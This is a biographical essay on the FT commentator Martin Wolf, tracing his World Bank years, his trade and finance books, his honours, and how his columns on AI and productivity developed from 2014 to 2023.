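# Martin Wolf: from World Bank economist to Financial Times commentator, and how he came to write about AI

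## Oxford, the World Bank and the Trade Policy Research Centre, 1967 to 1987

Martin Wolf (born in London in 1946) is a British journalist who has been the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times* since 1996. Since June 2026 he has written a series of columns on AI. He brings to the subject his training as a development economist and views on governments, markets and large organisations that he formed well before he became a journalist.

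Wolf says he took up economics because of his family's history. His parents were Jewish refugees, his father from Vienna and his mother from the Netherlands, and about thirty of his mother's close relatives died in the Holocaust. In his 2023 book, *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*, Wolf writes that this history makes him aware of how fragile civilisation is. He told Julia Ioffe in a 2009 New Republic profile, *Call of the Wolf*, that it also left him "extremely suspicious of political extremism" on the left and the right. He blamed much of his parents' catastrophe on the Great Depression, and the Depression on economic policy mistakes. If he was right, better policy might prevent a repeat, and in the 1960s the followers of John Maynard Keynes taught that economists existed to provide such policy.

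Wolf came to economics late. At his London day school, bright boys specialised in science or classics at fifteen. He was almost equally good at both, chose classics, and won a scholarship to read it at Corpus Christi College, Oxford, where he arrived in 1965. After five terms he switched to philosophy, politics and economics, which puts the change in 1967. He told The Politic, in *An Interview with Martin Wolf, Chief Economics Commentator at the Financial Times*, that he had become absorbed in politics and thought nobody could understand it without economics, so he took as much economics as he could.

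Wolf was active in the Labour Party at the time, as a social democrat. His heroes were Hugh Gaitskell, its former leader, and Anthony Crosland, whose *The Future of Socialism* argued that Labour could pursue equality without nationalising most of industry. Social democrats like him quarrelled with Marxists of many kinds over which side to take in the Cold War. Wolf, like his father, was anti-communist. His later move towards the free market was smaller than it might seem, because he had never wanted the state to run the economy.

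From Corpus he went to Nuffield College, Oxford, and left in 1971 with an MPhil in economics, for which he wrote no thesis. He has no PhD. When the interviewer in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* called him a PhD economist, Wolf corrected him, saying that he had never wanted to be an academic and that the World Bank had given him a very good job without a doctorate. Oxford still gave lectureships to people without doctorates at the time, and John Hicks, a Nobel laureate there, never took one.

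Wolf did find a circle of economists at Nuffield. The trade theorist Max Corden had arrived in 1967, and CEPR's *Trade theory and trade policy*, a memoir of Corden, describes how Corden, Hicks, Ian Little and James Mirrlees made Oxford a leading centre for international economics. Of these, Little was the most important to Wolf. Most development economists then believed that poor countries should build up industry behind high tariffs, because markets and exports would not industrialise them. Little, who had a special interest in India, thought this policy was making those countries poorer.

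### The World Bank, 1971 to 1981

The World Bank lends money to the governments of poorer countries for development. According to the Bank's short biography, *Martin Wolf*, he joined in 1971 through its Young Professional entry scheme for graduates and became a senior economist in the India Division in 1974. He worked on the core team of the first *World Development Report*, the Bank's yearly survey of development, in 1977 and 1978, and left in 1981. The London Speaker Bureau's *Martin Wolf* describes him as a senior economist in the trade division for ten years, but that was only part of his work at the Bank, though he was working on trade by the end.

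Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, was the Bank's president for most of that time. Wolf found him staggeringly impressive in person, in full command of the facts and of the institution, but came to reject his theory of development. McNamara thought poor countries were poor because they had too little capital, so more investment would make them grow. Since they could not save enough or earn enough foreign currency to pay for that investment, much of the money would have to come from outside, and the Bank could supply a good deal of it by lending more.

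Wolf (2004), in *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank*, an extract from his book *Why Globalization Works*, writes that every division then came under pressure to lend, almost regardless of the quality of the project or of the country's policies. Governments produced five-year plans to show where the money would go, but Wolf calls them all fictions, even India's sophisticated ones. Staff whose job was to get loans approved had little reason to say that a project was bad, and borrowers had little reason to refuse the money. A loan pays for itself only if what it funds earns at least the interest, and nobody involved was paid to check that it would, so the debts grew faster than the means of repaying them.

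By the early 1980s many developing countries could not repay their debts. Commercial banks had made most of the loans that went bad in Latin America, and a steep rise in American interest rates did much of the damage, so The New Republic is too simple when it traces the crises directly to McNamara's lending. The crises do support Wolf's narrower point that capital alone does not make a country grow and that borrowing it can leave a country worse off.

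His own evidence came from India, and it was about delay more than default. He worked on the country for three years and describes his chief function as justifying large amounts of aid. India was growing at about 3.5 per cent a year, and he thought it could manage 8. He had previously worked on South Korea, whose exports were growing at double-digit rates, but Indian officials replied that Korea was a small country and proved nothing. In *The master of the big picture*, a 2004 lunch interview, T. N. Ninan of the *Business Standard* retells two meetings that Wolf described to him from that time. One was with an official whose directorate matched the capacity it licensed to the demand it expected. Wolf asked whether a businessman who could make the same goods at half the price would get a licence. The official said that they would look at such a man very suspiciously. The answer made sense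 within that system, because a cheaper producer would take customers from factories the state had already approved, and licensed capacity would no longer match expected demand.

The other meeting was with a member of the Monopolies Commission. Wolf, who had just come from Calcutta and was shaken by the poverty there, asked him why the commission was blocking investment by international companies. The man replied that he wanted to avoid "the worst excesses of industrial capitalism".

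Wolf proposed that the Bank stop lending to India. Without the money, he argued, India would soon run short of foreign exchange and would have to change its policies. Nobody at the Bank would listen. India was its biggest customer, and the Bank gave up advice that India disliked. In 1991 India did run out of foreign exchange. After what Wolf calls two wasted decades, the finance minister, Manmohan Singh, pushed through the kind of reforms Wolf had wanted. Montek Ahluwalia, who had been Wolf's first boss at the Bank, helped Singh do it.

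He took three lessons from India: that policy makes a huge difference to growth, that a small, determined team can change policy, and that outsiders cannot impose the change. The third lesson is a little hard to reconcile with a plan to force India to act by cutting off its loans. Perhaps withdrawing loans is different from giving orders, but the reforms of 1991 also depended on having people like Singh and Ahluwalia in office, and they might not have been there if the crisis had come earlier.

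Wolf objected to more than the size of the Bank's loans. He thought that because it had to lend to governments, it had to assume that they represented their people's interests, although some were corrupt and a few vicious. Some borrowers did not need the money and others would not use it well, but the Bank's constitution did not allow it to concentrate on the often small group that needed the money and would use it well. He told Ioffe that the experience taught him how hard it is "for large institutions to make intelligent decisions". It also led him to a view he has kept, that someone can defend an open world economy without defending the institutions that oversee it, each of which must be judged on its merits.

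### From Labour towards the free market

Accounts differ on when his politics changed. According to The New Republic, he moved to the right at the Bank, out of disgust with McNamara's policies. Riley, in *Sermons for Princes*, a hostile but well-informed review in the *New Left Review*, places the change earlier, at Nuffield among Little's friends. Riley adds that the Fabian Society, a think tank tied to Labour, turned down a pamphlet Wolf had written attacking council housing and rent controls, and that this ended his links with the party. Wolf himself describes a slower change. He was sure of Keynesian economics when he began studying economics in the later 1960s but lost confidence in it during the 1970s, and he says that India influenced him very profoundly. These accounts are broadly consistent if he learned the argument at Oxford and was convinced of it by India's example.

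Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) was among the books that influenced Wolf from the early 1970s. Its argument is as much political as economic. Hayek argues that a government that plans an economy has to decide what people will produce and who will get it. Voters may agree that they want a plan, but they will not agree on its contents, and a parliament cannot settle thousands of such questions by debate. So it hands them to officials, who need the power to overrule anyone whose own plans get in the way, and freedom shrinks even if everyone involved means well. While Little's economics could show Wolf that controls made India poorer, Hayek offered a reason to fear controls even where they worked, and this must have had some influence on the son of refugees from Hitler.

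The influence lasted. A reviewer for the IMF's magazine (2004) thought that the first half of *Why Globalization Works* could be read as Hayek brought up to date. Wolf has said that he became more of a "classic liberal" than his father, and Quillette's *Crisis Management* (2023) calls the book a liberal's testament. But he never became a monetarist (an economist who would steer the economy mainly through the supply of money). He was interested in freeing trade and industry, and admits that he did not think much about finance at this time. He returned to Keynesian ideas later, when finance went wrong.

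### Clothing quotas and the Trade Policy Research Centre

In his last years at the Bank, Wolf turned to textiles and clothing, where rich countries imposed the controls. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which came into force on 1 January 1974, let them limit how much cloth and clothing each developing country sold them. The cost of these limits, known as import quotas, is easy to miss because no government bills anyone for it.

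Suppose foreign factories will sell a country as many shirts as it wants at £10 each. At that price, people buy 100 million shirts a year, 40 million from factories at home and 60 million from abroad. The government then limits imports to 30 million a year, and the shortage raises the price to £12. At the higher price, people buy only 90 million shirts, and home factories find it worthwhile to make 60 million of them.

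Shoppers pay £2 more on each of 90 million shirts, which is £180 million, and going without the other 10 million costs them roughly another £10 million. Of that £190 million, the home factories gain about £100 million, made up of £2 on each of the 40 million shirts they would have made anyway and an average of £1 on each of the extra 20 million, which cost them more than £10 each to make. Another £60 million goes to whoever holds the right to export the 30 million foreign shirts, which cost £10 each and now sell for £12. The remaining £30 million is wasted. A £2 tariff would have given that £60 million to the importing government. Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, it mostly went to firms in the exporting countries that had been in the trade long enough to hold quota. Firms in Hong Kong could trade these rights, so the rights had a market price there. The exporting country as a whole can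 still lose badly. In the example, its sales fall from £600 million to £360 million, and a new factory without quota cannot export at all.

In *Questions on International Trade in Textiles and Clothing*, Keesing and Wolf (1981) checked the trade figures against the usual defence of quotas, that cheap imports were about to wipe out the industry in Europe and America. Donald Keesing was Wolf's colleague on the Bank's Development Policy Staff, and the two had already written a book on the subject. They found that West Germany alone produced more textiles and clothing in 1976 than Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan combined. The developed countries' deficit in these goods in 1978 was under $7 billion, while they sold developing countries $169 billion of manufactures and bought $38 billion of manufactures from them. The trade mattered much more to the developing countries, because textiles and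 clothing made up 31 per cent of their manufactured exports.

The alarm had some basis for certain products. Low-cost suppliers had taken 59 per cent of the European Community's market for men's woven shirts and 48 per cent for women's blouses, and industry averages did not reflect the pressure on a shirt factory in Lancashire. Keesing and Wolf replied that people singled out such products as if an industry had to keep making everything it had ever made. Domestic demand and the balance of trade determine an industry's size, and the US industry's trade deficit was only 3 per cent of output.

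The same tables are relevant to Wolf's old argument with the Indian officials. India produced more textiles and clothing than South Korea in 1976, but exported 17 per cent of its output, compared with Korea's 55 per cent. The officials were partly right, because large countries do trade less of what they make, as Keesing and Wolf noted. But they also found that almost all clothing exports came from places where exporters could get imported materials on close to free-trade terms. Protecting domestic industry makes cloth, dyes and machines more expensive for exporters. Wolf reached a similar conclusion in his book for the Bank, *India's exports* (1982), where he examined the country's export subsidies and concluded that exporters needed more freedom, incentives they could count on, and higher profits.

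The 1981 article appeared in *The World Economy*, and its copyright belonged to the Trade Policy Research Centre, a free-market research organisation in London that has since closed. The Centre had also published Keesing and Wolf's book, *Textile Quotas Against Developing Countries*, in 1980. So when Wolf became its director of studies in 1981, in charge of its research, he already knew people there. Powerbase's *Trade Policy Research Centre* lists Corden and Little among its associates and names Wolf as one of the four people who did most to shape the programme. That list comes from the Centre's successor body, which had good reason to give generous credit.

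The Centre studied trade issues that tariff cuts had not addressed, including quotas and other non-tariff barriers, and ways to extend trade agreements to services and reduce support for farmers. Its audience was the negotiators at the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then set the rules of world trade, and the first three heads of GATT all took part in its activities. Some work by the Centre's associates entered the negotiations. CEPR traces the measure of farm subsidies that governments later used to a 1973 study by Tim Josling, another associate, who had built on Corden's work. Wolf continued to work on clothing, and the University of Nottingham lists a further study by him, *Costs of Protecting Jobs in Textiles and Clothing*, which the Centre published in 1984. In the invented shirt example, if making the extra 20 million shirts at home employs 10,000 people,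 shoppers pay £19,000 a year for each job protected.

He also wrote many letters to the *Financial Times* about tariffs, farm subsidies and the German textile industry. The New Republic reprints part of one from 1983, a reply to a Mr Smith who wanted the government to intervene after an oil shock. Wolf set out the argument he thought Smith was making, step by step. Economists can prove that free markets give the best result only if there are markets for every future contingency; there are no such markets, so the result is not the best possible; a co-ordinating agency might therefore improve on it; so the British government would. Wolf remarked that the argument "looks a little silly" when put like that. The last step changes "might" to "would", an error he was well placed to notice after spending three years writing justifications for loans to India. Geoffrey Owen, the editor of the *Financial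 Times*, hired him in 1987.

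## The Financial Times, the books and the honours, from 1987

Wolf joined the *Financial Times* as its chief economics leader writer. A leader is an unsigned editorial that gives the newspaper's view, not necessarily the writer's. He became an associate editor in 1990 and chief economics commentator in 1996, according to Nuffield College's *Honorary Fellow awarded by the Cercle d'Economia and the Kiel Institute* (2026). He was still chief economics commentator in June 2026, and the American Academy in Berlin, where he was a visitor that spring, also lists him as associate editor.

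For nine years he wrote without a byline and, as The New Republic reports, sometimes argued for positions he did not hold. This bothered him, as he had already spent years at the World Bank justifying loans he thought harmful. A leader writer has to persuade his colleagues before he can address the public, and he cannot easily contradict what the paper wrote last month. A columnist can disagree with his own paper, but his byline tells readers who is responsible for any mistakes.

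His way of arguing changed less than his position. John Gapper, who used to edit him, said that Wolf first summarises your argument and two minutes later has trashed it. Wolf had treated Mr Smith in much the same way in 1983. His columns have footnotes and charts because he writes for ministers, central bankers and financiers. The economist Paul Krugman, then a columnist at the *New York Times*, said he would lose too many readers if he wrote like that.

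Wolf knows many of the people he writes about. In 2009 Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary and an old friend, telephoned him to defend a new plan for the government to help private investors buy bad assets from banks. Wolf listened politely and the next day attacked it in print as the "vulture fund relief scheme". *Martin Wolf's "The old global economic order is dead"* (2025), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, questions his independence. It describes him as a regular at the central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, and suggests that he accepts Ben Bernanke's "savings glut" theory because he needs to get on with Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. That is a guess about motive, and Wolf had other reasons for accepting the theory. But the Geithner story doesn't fully answer the charge, because a columnist can attack a friend's scheme and still share most of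 the friend's assumptions.

### Two books in defence of open trade

*The Resistible Appeal of Fortress Europe* (1994) is a short book against closing the European Union's market to cheap imports, and it extends Wolf's earlier argument about clothing quotas. That year the economist Adrian Wood argued that trade with developing countries was hurting unskilled workers in rich ones far more than most economists believed. The usual reply, that the country as a whole gains enough to compensate the losers, is sound only where governments do compensate them, and often they did not.

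Wolf's position has since moved. In *Imbalances are back on the global agenda*, a column from May, Wolf (2026) treated Donald Trump's tariffs as partly a delayed result of the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s. A month later, in *Speech in Response to Award of the Cercle d'Economia Award*, Wolf (2026) recommended "defending EU industry against a predatory China and a protectionist US", which is hard to reconcile with the 1994 book. He justifies this by arguing that good factories are only part of the reason for China's trade surplus, which was $1.2 trillion in 2025. Chinese households consume only 40 per cent of national output, so the country has to send the resulting surplus of savings and goods abroad.

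*Why Globalization Works* (2004) is a longer defence of globalisation, the growing integration of national economies through trade, investment and finance. Protesters had repeatedly disrupted summits since 1999, and Wolf wrote the book to persuade people, not as an academic study. He argued that opening their economies had helped China and India lift vast numbers of people out of poverty, and that the poorest countries suffered from too little globalisation and from bad government.

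Robert Wade of the London School of Economics, who had debated the subject with Wolf in *Prospect* magazine in 2002, objected that China and India were odd examples to cite in support of the free market, since both had grown quickly behind high tariffs and capital controls. Wolf answered that the direction of change matters more than the starting point, and that both countries had been liberalising. His answer is fairly convincing for trade but less so for finance, the subject of his next book, because capital controls helped to protect China and India from the Asian crisis of 1997.

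### *Fixing Global Finance* and the three balances

Wolf finished *Fixing Global Finance* in 2007 and published it in 2008. It starts from the fact that financial crises were more common when governments were freeing finance than when they controlled it more tightly, which was awkward for a supporter of open markets. Wolf cites a count of 139 crises between 1973 and 1997, against 38 between 1945 and 1971, as the Marxist political theorist Callinicos (2009) notes in his review.

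The Asian crisis did most to shape what came next. Countries such as Thailand and South Korea had taken on large short-term debts in foreign currency. When lenders lost confidence, the local currencies fell and the debts became much harder to repay. Wolf said in a March 2009 talk, summarised in Chicago Booth's *Fixing the Global Economy* (2009), that policymakers in emerging economies concluded it was "sensationally dangerous" to finance an investment boom with very large foreign deficits. So their countries held down their currencies, exported more than they imported, and saved the proceeds. By March 2007 the world's foreign currency reserves had reached $5.3 trillion, of which China held $1.2 trillion. Much of the money went to the United States, which was absorbing about 70 per cent of the rest of the world's surplus savings.

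Economists call these large, lasting surpluses in some countries, with matching deficits in others, global imbalances. Somebody in America had to do the borrowing, and Wolf uses a piece of accounting to work out who. Whatever one person spends, another receives. If we divide everyone who deals with a country into its private sector (households and firms), its government and foreigners, and subtract each group's spending from its income, the three results must add up to nothing:

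private balance + government balance + foreign balance = 0

The foreign balance is positive when foreigners earn more from the country than they spend there, which means the country has a current account deficit. Suppose foreigners run a surplus of 5 per cent of GDP with a country whose private sector is in balance. Its government must then have a deficit of 5 per cent, because 0 − 5 + 5 = 0. If the government balances its budget, either households and firms must go 5 per cent of GDP into deficit or the foreign surplus must disappear. The surplus may disappear because exports rise, or because budget cuts make people poorer and they buy fewer imports.

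The American current account deficit was about 5 per cent of GDP in 2005, according to The New York Review of Books. Firms ran a financial surplus from late 2001 to early 2007, so the borrowers were the government and households, which borrowed much of their share against their homes. Wolf called the United States the world's "borrower and spender of last resort". At the time he thought this was useful, because the world would have had a recession if nobody had spent what Asia was saving.

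The accounting identity cannot show whether the foreign surplus led to American overspending or followed from it. The New York Review of Books describes a rival explanation, popular with conservatives, in which the American authorities gave Americans the money to overspend and the foreign surplus followed. Wolf's best evidence against this was that real interest rates were very low around the world, as one would expect if foreign savers were seeking places to invest. Heavy American borrowing ought to have pushed rates up. However, the Federal Reserve's own low rates could explain some of this.

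Callinicos's main complaint is that Wolf treated financial crises as something that happens to emerging economies when they liberalise badly, whereas the next crisis began in the United States. Wolf also said very little about Japan, a rich country whose bubble had burst at the start of the 1990s. The criticism is fair, and Wolf in effect corrected the omission in his Chicago talk. He now blamed the crisis partly on global imbalances, but also on a credit boom that had been building in rich countries since the early 1980s and on a financial industry that invented products to meet the demand for safe investments with high returns.

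Callinicos, a Marxist, also objects to Wolf's remedy. Wolf wanted Americans gradually to save more and the Chinese to save less, and he wanted emerging economies to become able to borrow in their own currencies. Callinicos argues that China does not decide as a whole how much to save. Wolf had pointed out that much of the recent rise in Chinese saving came from state companies that had shed workers and kept the profits. The insiders who controlled that money did not want it to go to households. Nearly twenty years later Chinese consumption is still very low, so Callinicos seems to have been right about the resistance.

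### What the crisis of 2008 changed

When European governments negotiated the Maastricht treaty, Wolf argued that a monetary union would be fragile without a common budget, which would require a political union. He had also criticised earlier financial bubbles, and in March 2007 he warned in a column that Spain's boom would end in pain. But he admits in the preface to *The Shifts and the Shocks* that he did not foresee a meltdown of the Western financial system, and that his mental picture of the economy did not allow for one. He told The New Republic that he had never expected to come so close to the 1930s again in his lifetime.

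By February 2008 he was warning of "the mother of all meltdowns". A month later, when the Federal Reserve helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, he wrote that the dream of global free-market capitalism had died. He then called for governments and central banks to provide large-scale support through heavy public borrowing to keep up spending, very low interest rates, newly created money and state aid for the banks. He now wrote that Keynes "offers us the best way to think about the financial crisis". He often criticised the Obama administration from the left for doing too little.

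Wolf was so insistent because of the three balances. In a 2012 article he calculated that the American private sector had moved towards surplus by 11.2 per cent of GDP between the third quarter of 2007 and the second quarter of 2009, as frightened households and firms cut their spending and paid down debt. The other two balances together had to move towards deficit by the same amount, and the government's balance moved most. Tax revenue fell and benefit payments rose without anyone deciding on a bigger deficit. If the government had tried to prevent this by cutting spending, it would have reduced private incomes further, leaving people even less to pay their debts with.

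Wolf wrote that no important change in fiscal policy explained the deficit. This is slightly too strong, because Congress passed a stimulus of nearly $800 billion in February 2009, though most of that money had yet to go out. In 2011 he used the same argument against the Bank for International Settlements, a club of central banks, which wanted governments and private borrowers to cut their debts together. Mike Norman Economics' *Martin Wolf schools BIS on sectoral balances* (2011) quotes him asking whether the bank knew that "every sector cannot run financial surpluses at the same time". He also made this case against British budget cuts. In a 2015 talk, which Stephens recommends in *Martin Wolf on the UK's Sectoral Balances* (2015), he called the idea of a British public debt crisis "a fantasy".

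The argument does not always favour more public borrowing. In his May 2026 column, Wolf says the American private sector has moved into balance, so government borrowing is now the domestic counterpart of the country's external deficit. This roughly matches the worked example. The IMF forecast a government deficit of 7.5 per cent of GDP for 2026, and the current account deficit was about 4 per cent in 2024. Those figures imply a private-sector surplus of a few per cent. Wolf wants the government deficit to come down, but he expects a global slowdown if China and the European Union do not spend more at the same time.

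Wolf still supported open trade after 2008, but he changed his mind about finance, partly by applying to banks what he already believed about the World Bank. At Citigroup, he told The New Republic, ten or eleven layers of staff separated the chief executive from the people making subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit). The people in between earned their rewards by giving the impression that all was well. Nobody at the top would therefore hear from a junior who thought the loans made no sense, and Wolf sees it as his job to speak for that junior.

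### The Independent Commission on Banking

In June 2010 the British government appointed Wolf to the Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist John Vickers. He was the only journalist among its five members, two of whom had run large parts of banks. The commission reported in September 2011.

The commission's main proposal was a ring-fence between retail banking and investment banking. Suppose one company takes deposits, runs cash machines and also trades securities. If it has £30 billion of capital and the traders lose £40 billion, the whole company fails, and the government has to rescue the traders to keep the cash machines working. Under the commission's plan, the retail bank is a separate subsidiary with its own board and with capital that the traders cannot use. The traders can still belong to the same group, but the government can let them fail. The commission also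 wanted large retail banks to hold equity (shareholders' money, which takes the first losses) worth at least 10 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk.

Critics pointed out that a ring-fence would not have saved Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that failed in 2007 and did little investment banking, or Lehman Brothers, which had no high-street branches. The ring-fence was meant to make failures easier to deal with, but it could not prevent losses on bad mortgages, which is a reason for the extra capital. Naked Capitalism regards the outcome as a defeat, because Wolf and his allies at the Bank of England had campaigned for something nearer to full separation and the Treasury resisted. Parliament still put a ring-fence into law in 2013, and the large banks had to comply from 2019.

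### *The Shifts and the Shocks* and *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*

Wolf went further than the commission in *The Shifts and the Shocks* (2014). The shocks are the financial crises in America and then in the eurozone, and the shifts are the slower changes that led to them, including global imbalances, freer finance and rising inequality. He argues that rich economies had come to depend on credit booms. Too much income was going to people and countries that saved it, so spending was high enough to keep everyone in work only while others borrowed recklessly.

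This creates a difficulty for a banking reformer, because if reckless lending kept people in work, safer banks will leave a shortfall in demand. Wolf saw this, and was prepared to let governments make up the shortfall with spending that the central bank pays for by creating money. He also wanted banks to hold much more capital, and took seriously an old proposal to stop them from creating money by making loans. BCG's *Coping with a Still-Fragile Global Finance System*, an interview from November 2014, describes his view that policymakers were far from having solved the problems behind the crisis. In 2015 he was still saying that the imbalances remained and that weak demand for credit was keeping interest rates low, according to CFA Institute's *Martin Wolf How Markets Can Be Rebalanced*.

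The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff, an admirer of Wolf's column, read the same evidence differently. He argued in 2015 that growth is always slow after a debt crisis because borrowers spend years paying down their debts, and that it recovers when they finish. On this view, there was no permanent shortage of demand and less need for radical remedies. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 and the higher interest rates that followed fit Rogoff's account rather better than Wolf's, although the pandemic and the war in Ukraine make those years a poor test of either.

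Wolf turned to politics in *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* (2023). Democratic capitalism is his name for the pairing of a market economy with liberal democracy, and he thinks each needs the other. A market economy gives people a living that does not depend on the ruler's favour, so a politician can lose an election without losing everything. Democracy gives those who do badly in the market a say in its rules and a reason to put up with it. The pairing is in danger when people use wealth to buy political power, or when politicians use their power to take wealth.

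According to Wolf, the pairing is failing because the economy stopped performing well. Productivity (output per hour worked) grew slowly, secure jobs for people without degrees disappeared, and too many of the rich lived on what he calls rents, which are income from a privileged position rather than from producing more. Then the financial crisis convinced many voters that the people in charge were incompetent and unfair, and some of them turned to demagogues. Borrowing from Franklin Roosevelt, Wolf calls for widely shared growth, good jobs, equal opportunity, security for those who need it and an end to special privileges. He wants governments to pursue these goals through gradual reform.

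Political scientists such as Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart put more weight on culture, and see the populist vote as largely a reaction by older and more traditional voters to changing values. Wolf accepts that these resentments exist, but replies that they had existed for decades and that economic disappointment gave them their force. The timing fits his argument in Britain and the United States, but fits less well in Poland, where populists won in 2015 after years of strong growth.

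Wolf has no real answer to a version of Callinicos's old objection: if the rich have bought the political system, who will pass the reforms? In his gloomier moods he does not claim to have one. In May 2026 he put the chances of timely action on global imbalances "close to zero". In his speech that June, he called for a European fiscal union and conceded that such dreams might be politically unrealistic, but added that refusing to change would probably hurt more.

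### Reputation and honours

Other economists rate him highly. In 2009 Lawrence Summers called him probably the most thoughtful and professionally informed economic journalist in the world, and Rogoff called him the premier writer on finance and economics. Mohamed El-Erian, then head of the bond investor PIMCO, thought him by far the most influential economic columnist. Summers was a friend and El-Erian a protégé, so their praise should count for slightly less. Krugman, who is willing to be rude about economists, wrote in 2012 that Wolf's lack of a PhD "matters not at all", and in 2025 he recorded a series of conversations with him for the *Financial Times*. Callinicos counts Wolf among capitalism's hired prize-fighters, but even he calls him "very far from being a fool".

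The biographies from the American Academy in Berlin and the University of Nottingham list most of his earlier honours. INOMICS's *Global Economy Prize 2026 Awarded to Sabine Weyand and Martin Wolf* (2026) and Nuffield College report the latest.

- **1989 and 1997:** Wincott Foundation senior prize, for excellence in financial journalism (joint winner both times)
- **1994:** RTZ David Watt memorial prize
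- **2000:** CBE, a British state honour, for services to financial journalism
- **2006 to 2018:** honorary doctorates from Nottingham and the London School of Economics (both 2006), Warwick (2009), Kingston (2010), Macquarie (2012) and KU Leuven (2018)
- **2009:** Ludwig Erhard prize, for economic commentary
- **2012:** Ischia International Journalism Prize
- **2013:** Overseas Press Club of America prize, for the year's best commentary on international news
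- **2019:** Gerald Loeb lifetime achievement award, for business journalism
- **2026:** Cercle d'Economia prize for European construction, for his support of the European project and his opposition to Brexit
- **2026:** Kiel Institute's Global Economy Prize, with the EU trade official Sabine Weyand, for his work on economic populism, threats to globalisation, and democratic capitalism

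## How he came to write about AI, 2014 to 2025

Wolf began writing about AI because of a puzzle about productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a quarter of a century later that was still true. In February 2014 Wolf wrote two columns, which The Irish Times reprinted, about *The Second Machine Age*, a book in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) predicted that machines would soon multiply human intelligence as engines had multiplied muscle. Wolf asked why, if they were right, American output per hour was growing so slowly.

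Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered that the statistics missed much of the gain. Skype and Wikipedia were cheap or free, so they added little to measured output however much people valued them. Nobody could buy an iPhone before June 2007, so its price was in effect infinite until then, and no price index recorded the fall. Wolf found this quite plausible in 2014, but worried more about who would get the gains. In the second column, *Enslave the robots and free the poor*, he cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from automation, most of them low-paid. He doubted that education would rescue these workers, because nobody knew what skills employers would want in thirty years. He suggested a basic income for every adult, funded by taxes on pollution, land and intellectual property. He wrote that without such a policy there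 might be a few huge winners and a vast number of losers, an outcome he called "techno-feudalism".

### The sceptical article of 2015

A year later, Wolf was more sceptical. *Same as It Ever Was*, his article in the July/August 2015 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, grew out of the 2014 columns and repeats some passages almost word for word. But he had earlier called the rise of intelligent machines a moment in history, and he now wrote that it would be a big moment "if it comes".

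He took his main evidence from the economist Robert Gordon. American output per worker grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.4 per cent from 1972 to 1996 and 1.3 per cent from 2004 to 2012. Growth returned to its old pace only between 1996 and 2004, when businesses were adopting email and the internet. Output per worker doubles in about thirty years at 2.3 per cent annual growth, but takes about fifty-four years at 1.3 per cent.

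Wolf still accepted that the statistics missed a lot, but now replied that they always had, including most of the benefit of electric light, vaccines and clean running water. Unmeasured gains could explain the slowdown only if they were larger than before, and he thought they were much smaller. He asked "Who cares about Facebook" in comparison with the arrival of the telephone.

He had two reasons to expect the slowdown to last. The first was that the inventions of the late nineteenth century changed energy, transport, sanitation, food and housing all at once, while computers had mainly changed how people handle information. Many of the social changes that came with the earlier inventions could also happen only once, such as the rise in the share of young Americans finishing high school from under 10 per cent in 1900 to roughly 80 per cent by 1970. The second reason was that industries with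 fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Manufacturing was by then only about an eighth of American output, so even productivity growth of 4 per cent a year there would add just half a percentage point to overall growth.

Defenders of computers usually argued that the gains would take time. In 1989 the economic historian Paul David had pointed out how long factories took to adapt to electricity. Wolf replied that another quarter of a century had passed and the gains had still not come, apart from the brief upturn around 2000. He thought the inventions that people were excited about, including 3-D printing, driverless cars and big data, were rather small. He did not expect profound change in the next decade or two.

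He made one exception, for the "technological singularity" that some people expected, in which intelligent machines improve themselves in a rapid cycle and leave humans behind. "Is that imminent? I have no idea," he wrote. He found such a world hard to imagine and wondered whether people could find meaning in it.

Szudejko (2015), in *Same as It Ever Was*, a summary for the CFA Institute, objected that Wolf's conclusions rested on assumptions rather than systematic evidence. This is unfair to his account of the past, which Gordon's figures support well, but it is a reasonable criticism of his forecast. An economist in 1870 could not have worked out from past growth that electric light and a usable petrol engine were about ten years away. Wolf thought people could often foresee big inventions, as Jules Verne had. But that only helps a forecast if they foresee the right ones, and Wolf's list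 included software that could write and reason only under the heading of the singularity.

The magazine printed his article right after one in which Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) asked whether human workers would go the way of horses, a comparison they took from the economist Wassily Leontief. They noted that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Like Wolf, they thought machines were unlikely to replace human labour within a decade, so he and they disagreed less about the next ten years than his subtitle, "Why the Techno-optimists Are Wrong", suggests.

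### How automation and slow growth can go together

In June 2018 Wolf took up the horse question himself in a column. Ostrum's *Jobs and the machine* (2018) includes its opening, and the column's Spanish version, El Cronista's *No hay buenas noticias para el trabajo*, gives his answer. He drew largely on Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, who thought machines would eventually do most existing jobs better and more cheaply than people. Turner explained Solow's puzzle by arguing that workers who lose jobs in productive industries move to less productive ones.

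Suppose 100 factory workers each produce £50 of goods an hour and 100 carers each produce £20 of care, an average of £35. New machines then let 50 people make everything the factory made before, and the other 50 become carers. Factory productivity has doubled, but the average has risen by only 14 per cent, to £40. If factory productivity doubles again and another 25 people move into care, the average rises by 6 per cent, to £42.50. The example assumes that nobody wants more factory goods as they get cheaper, which exaggerates the effect. But it shows how rapid automation and disappointing growth can coexist, whereas in 2015 Wolf had treated disappointing growth mainly as a sign that the technology was minor.

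Turner added that many displaced people end up in work that takes income from others without producing much, such as lobbying or high-speed trading. Wolf concluded that slow growth and rising inequality were incompatible with a stable democracy, an argument he later developed in *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*.

### The column of May 2023

Wolf (2023) returned to the example of horses in *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence*, a column of 10 May. Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1900 and has since lost about three-quarters of them. He asked whether humans might also become an outmoded technology. He reported that people thought the threat remote, but he called that view "a matter of belief".

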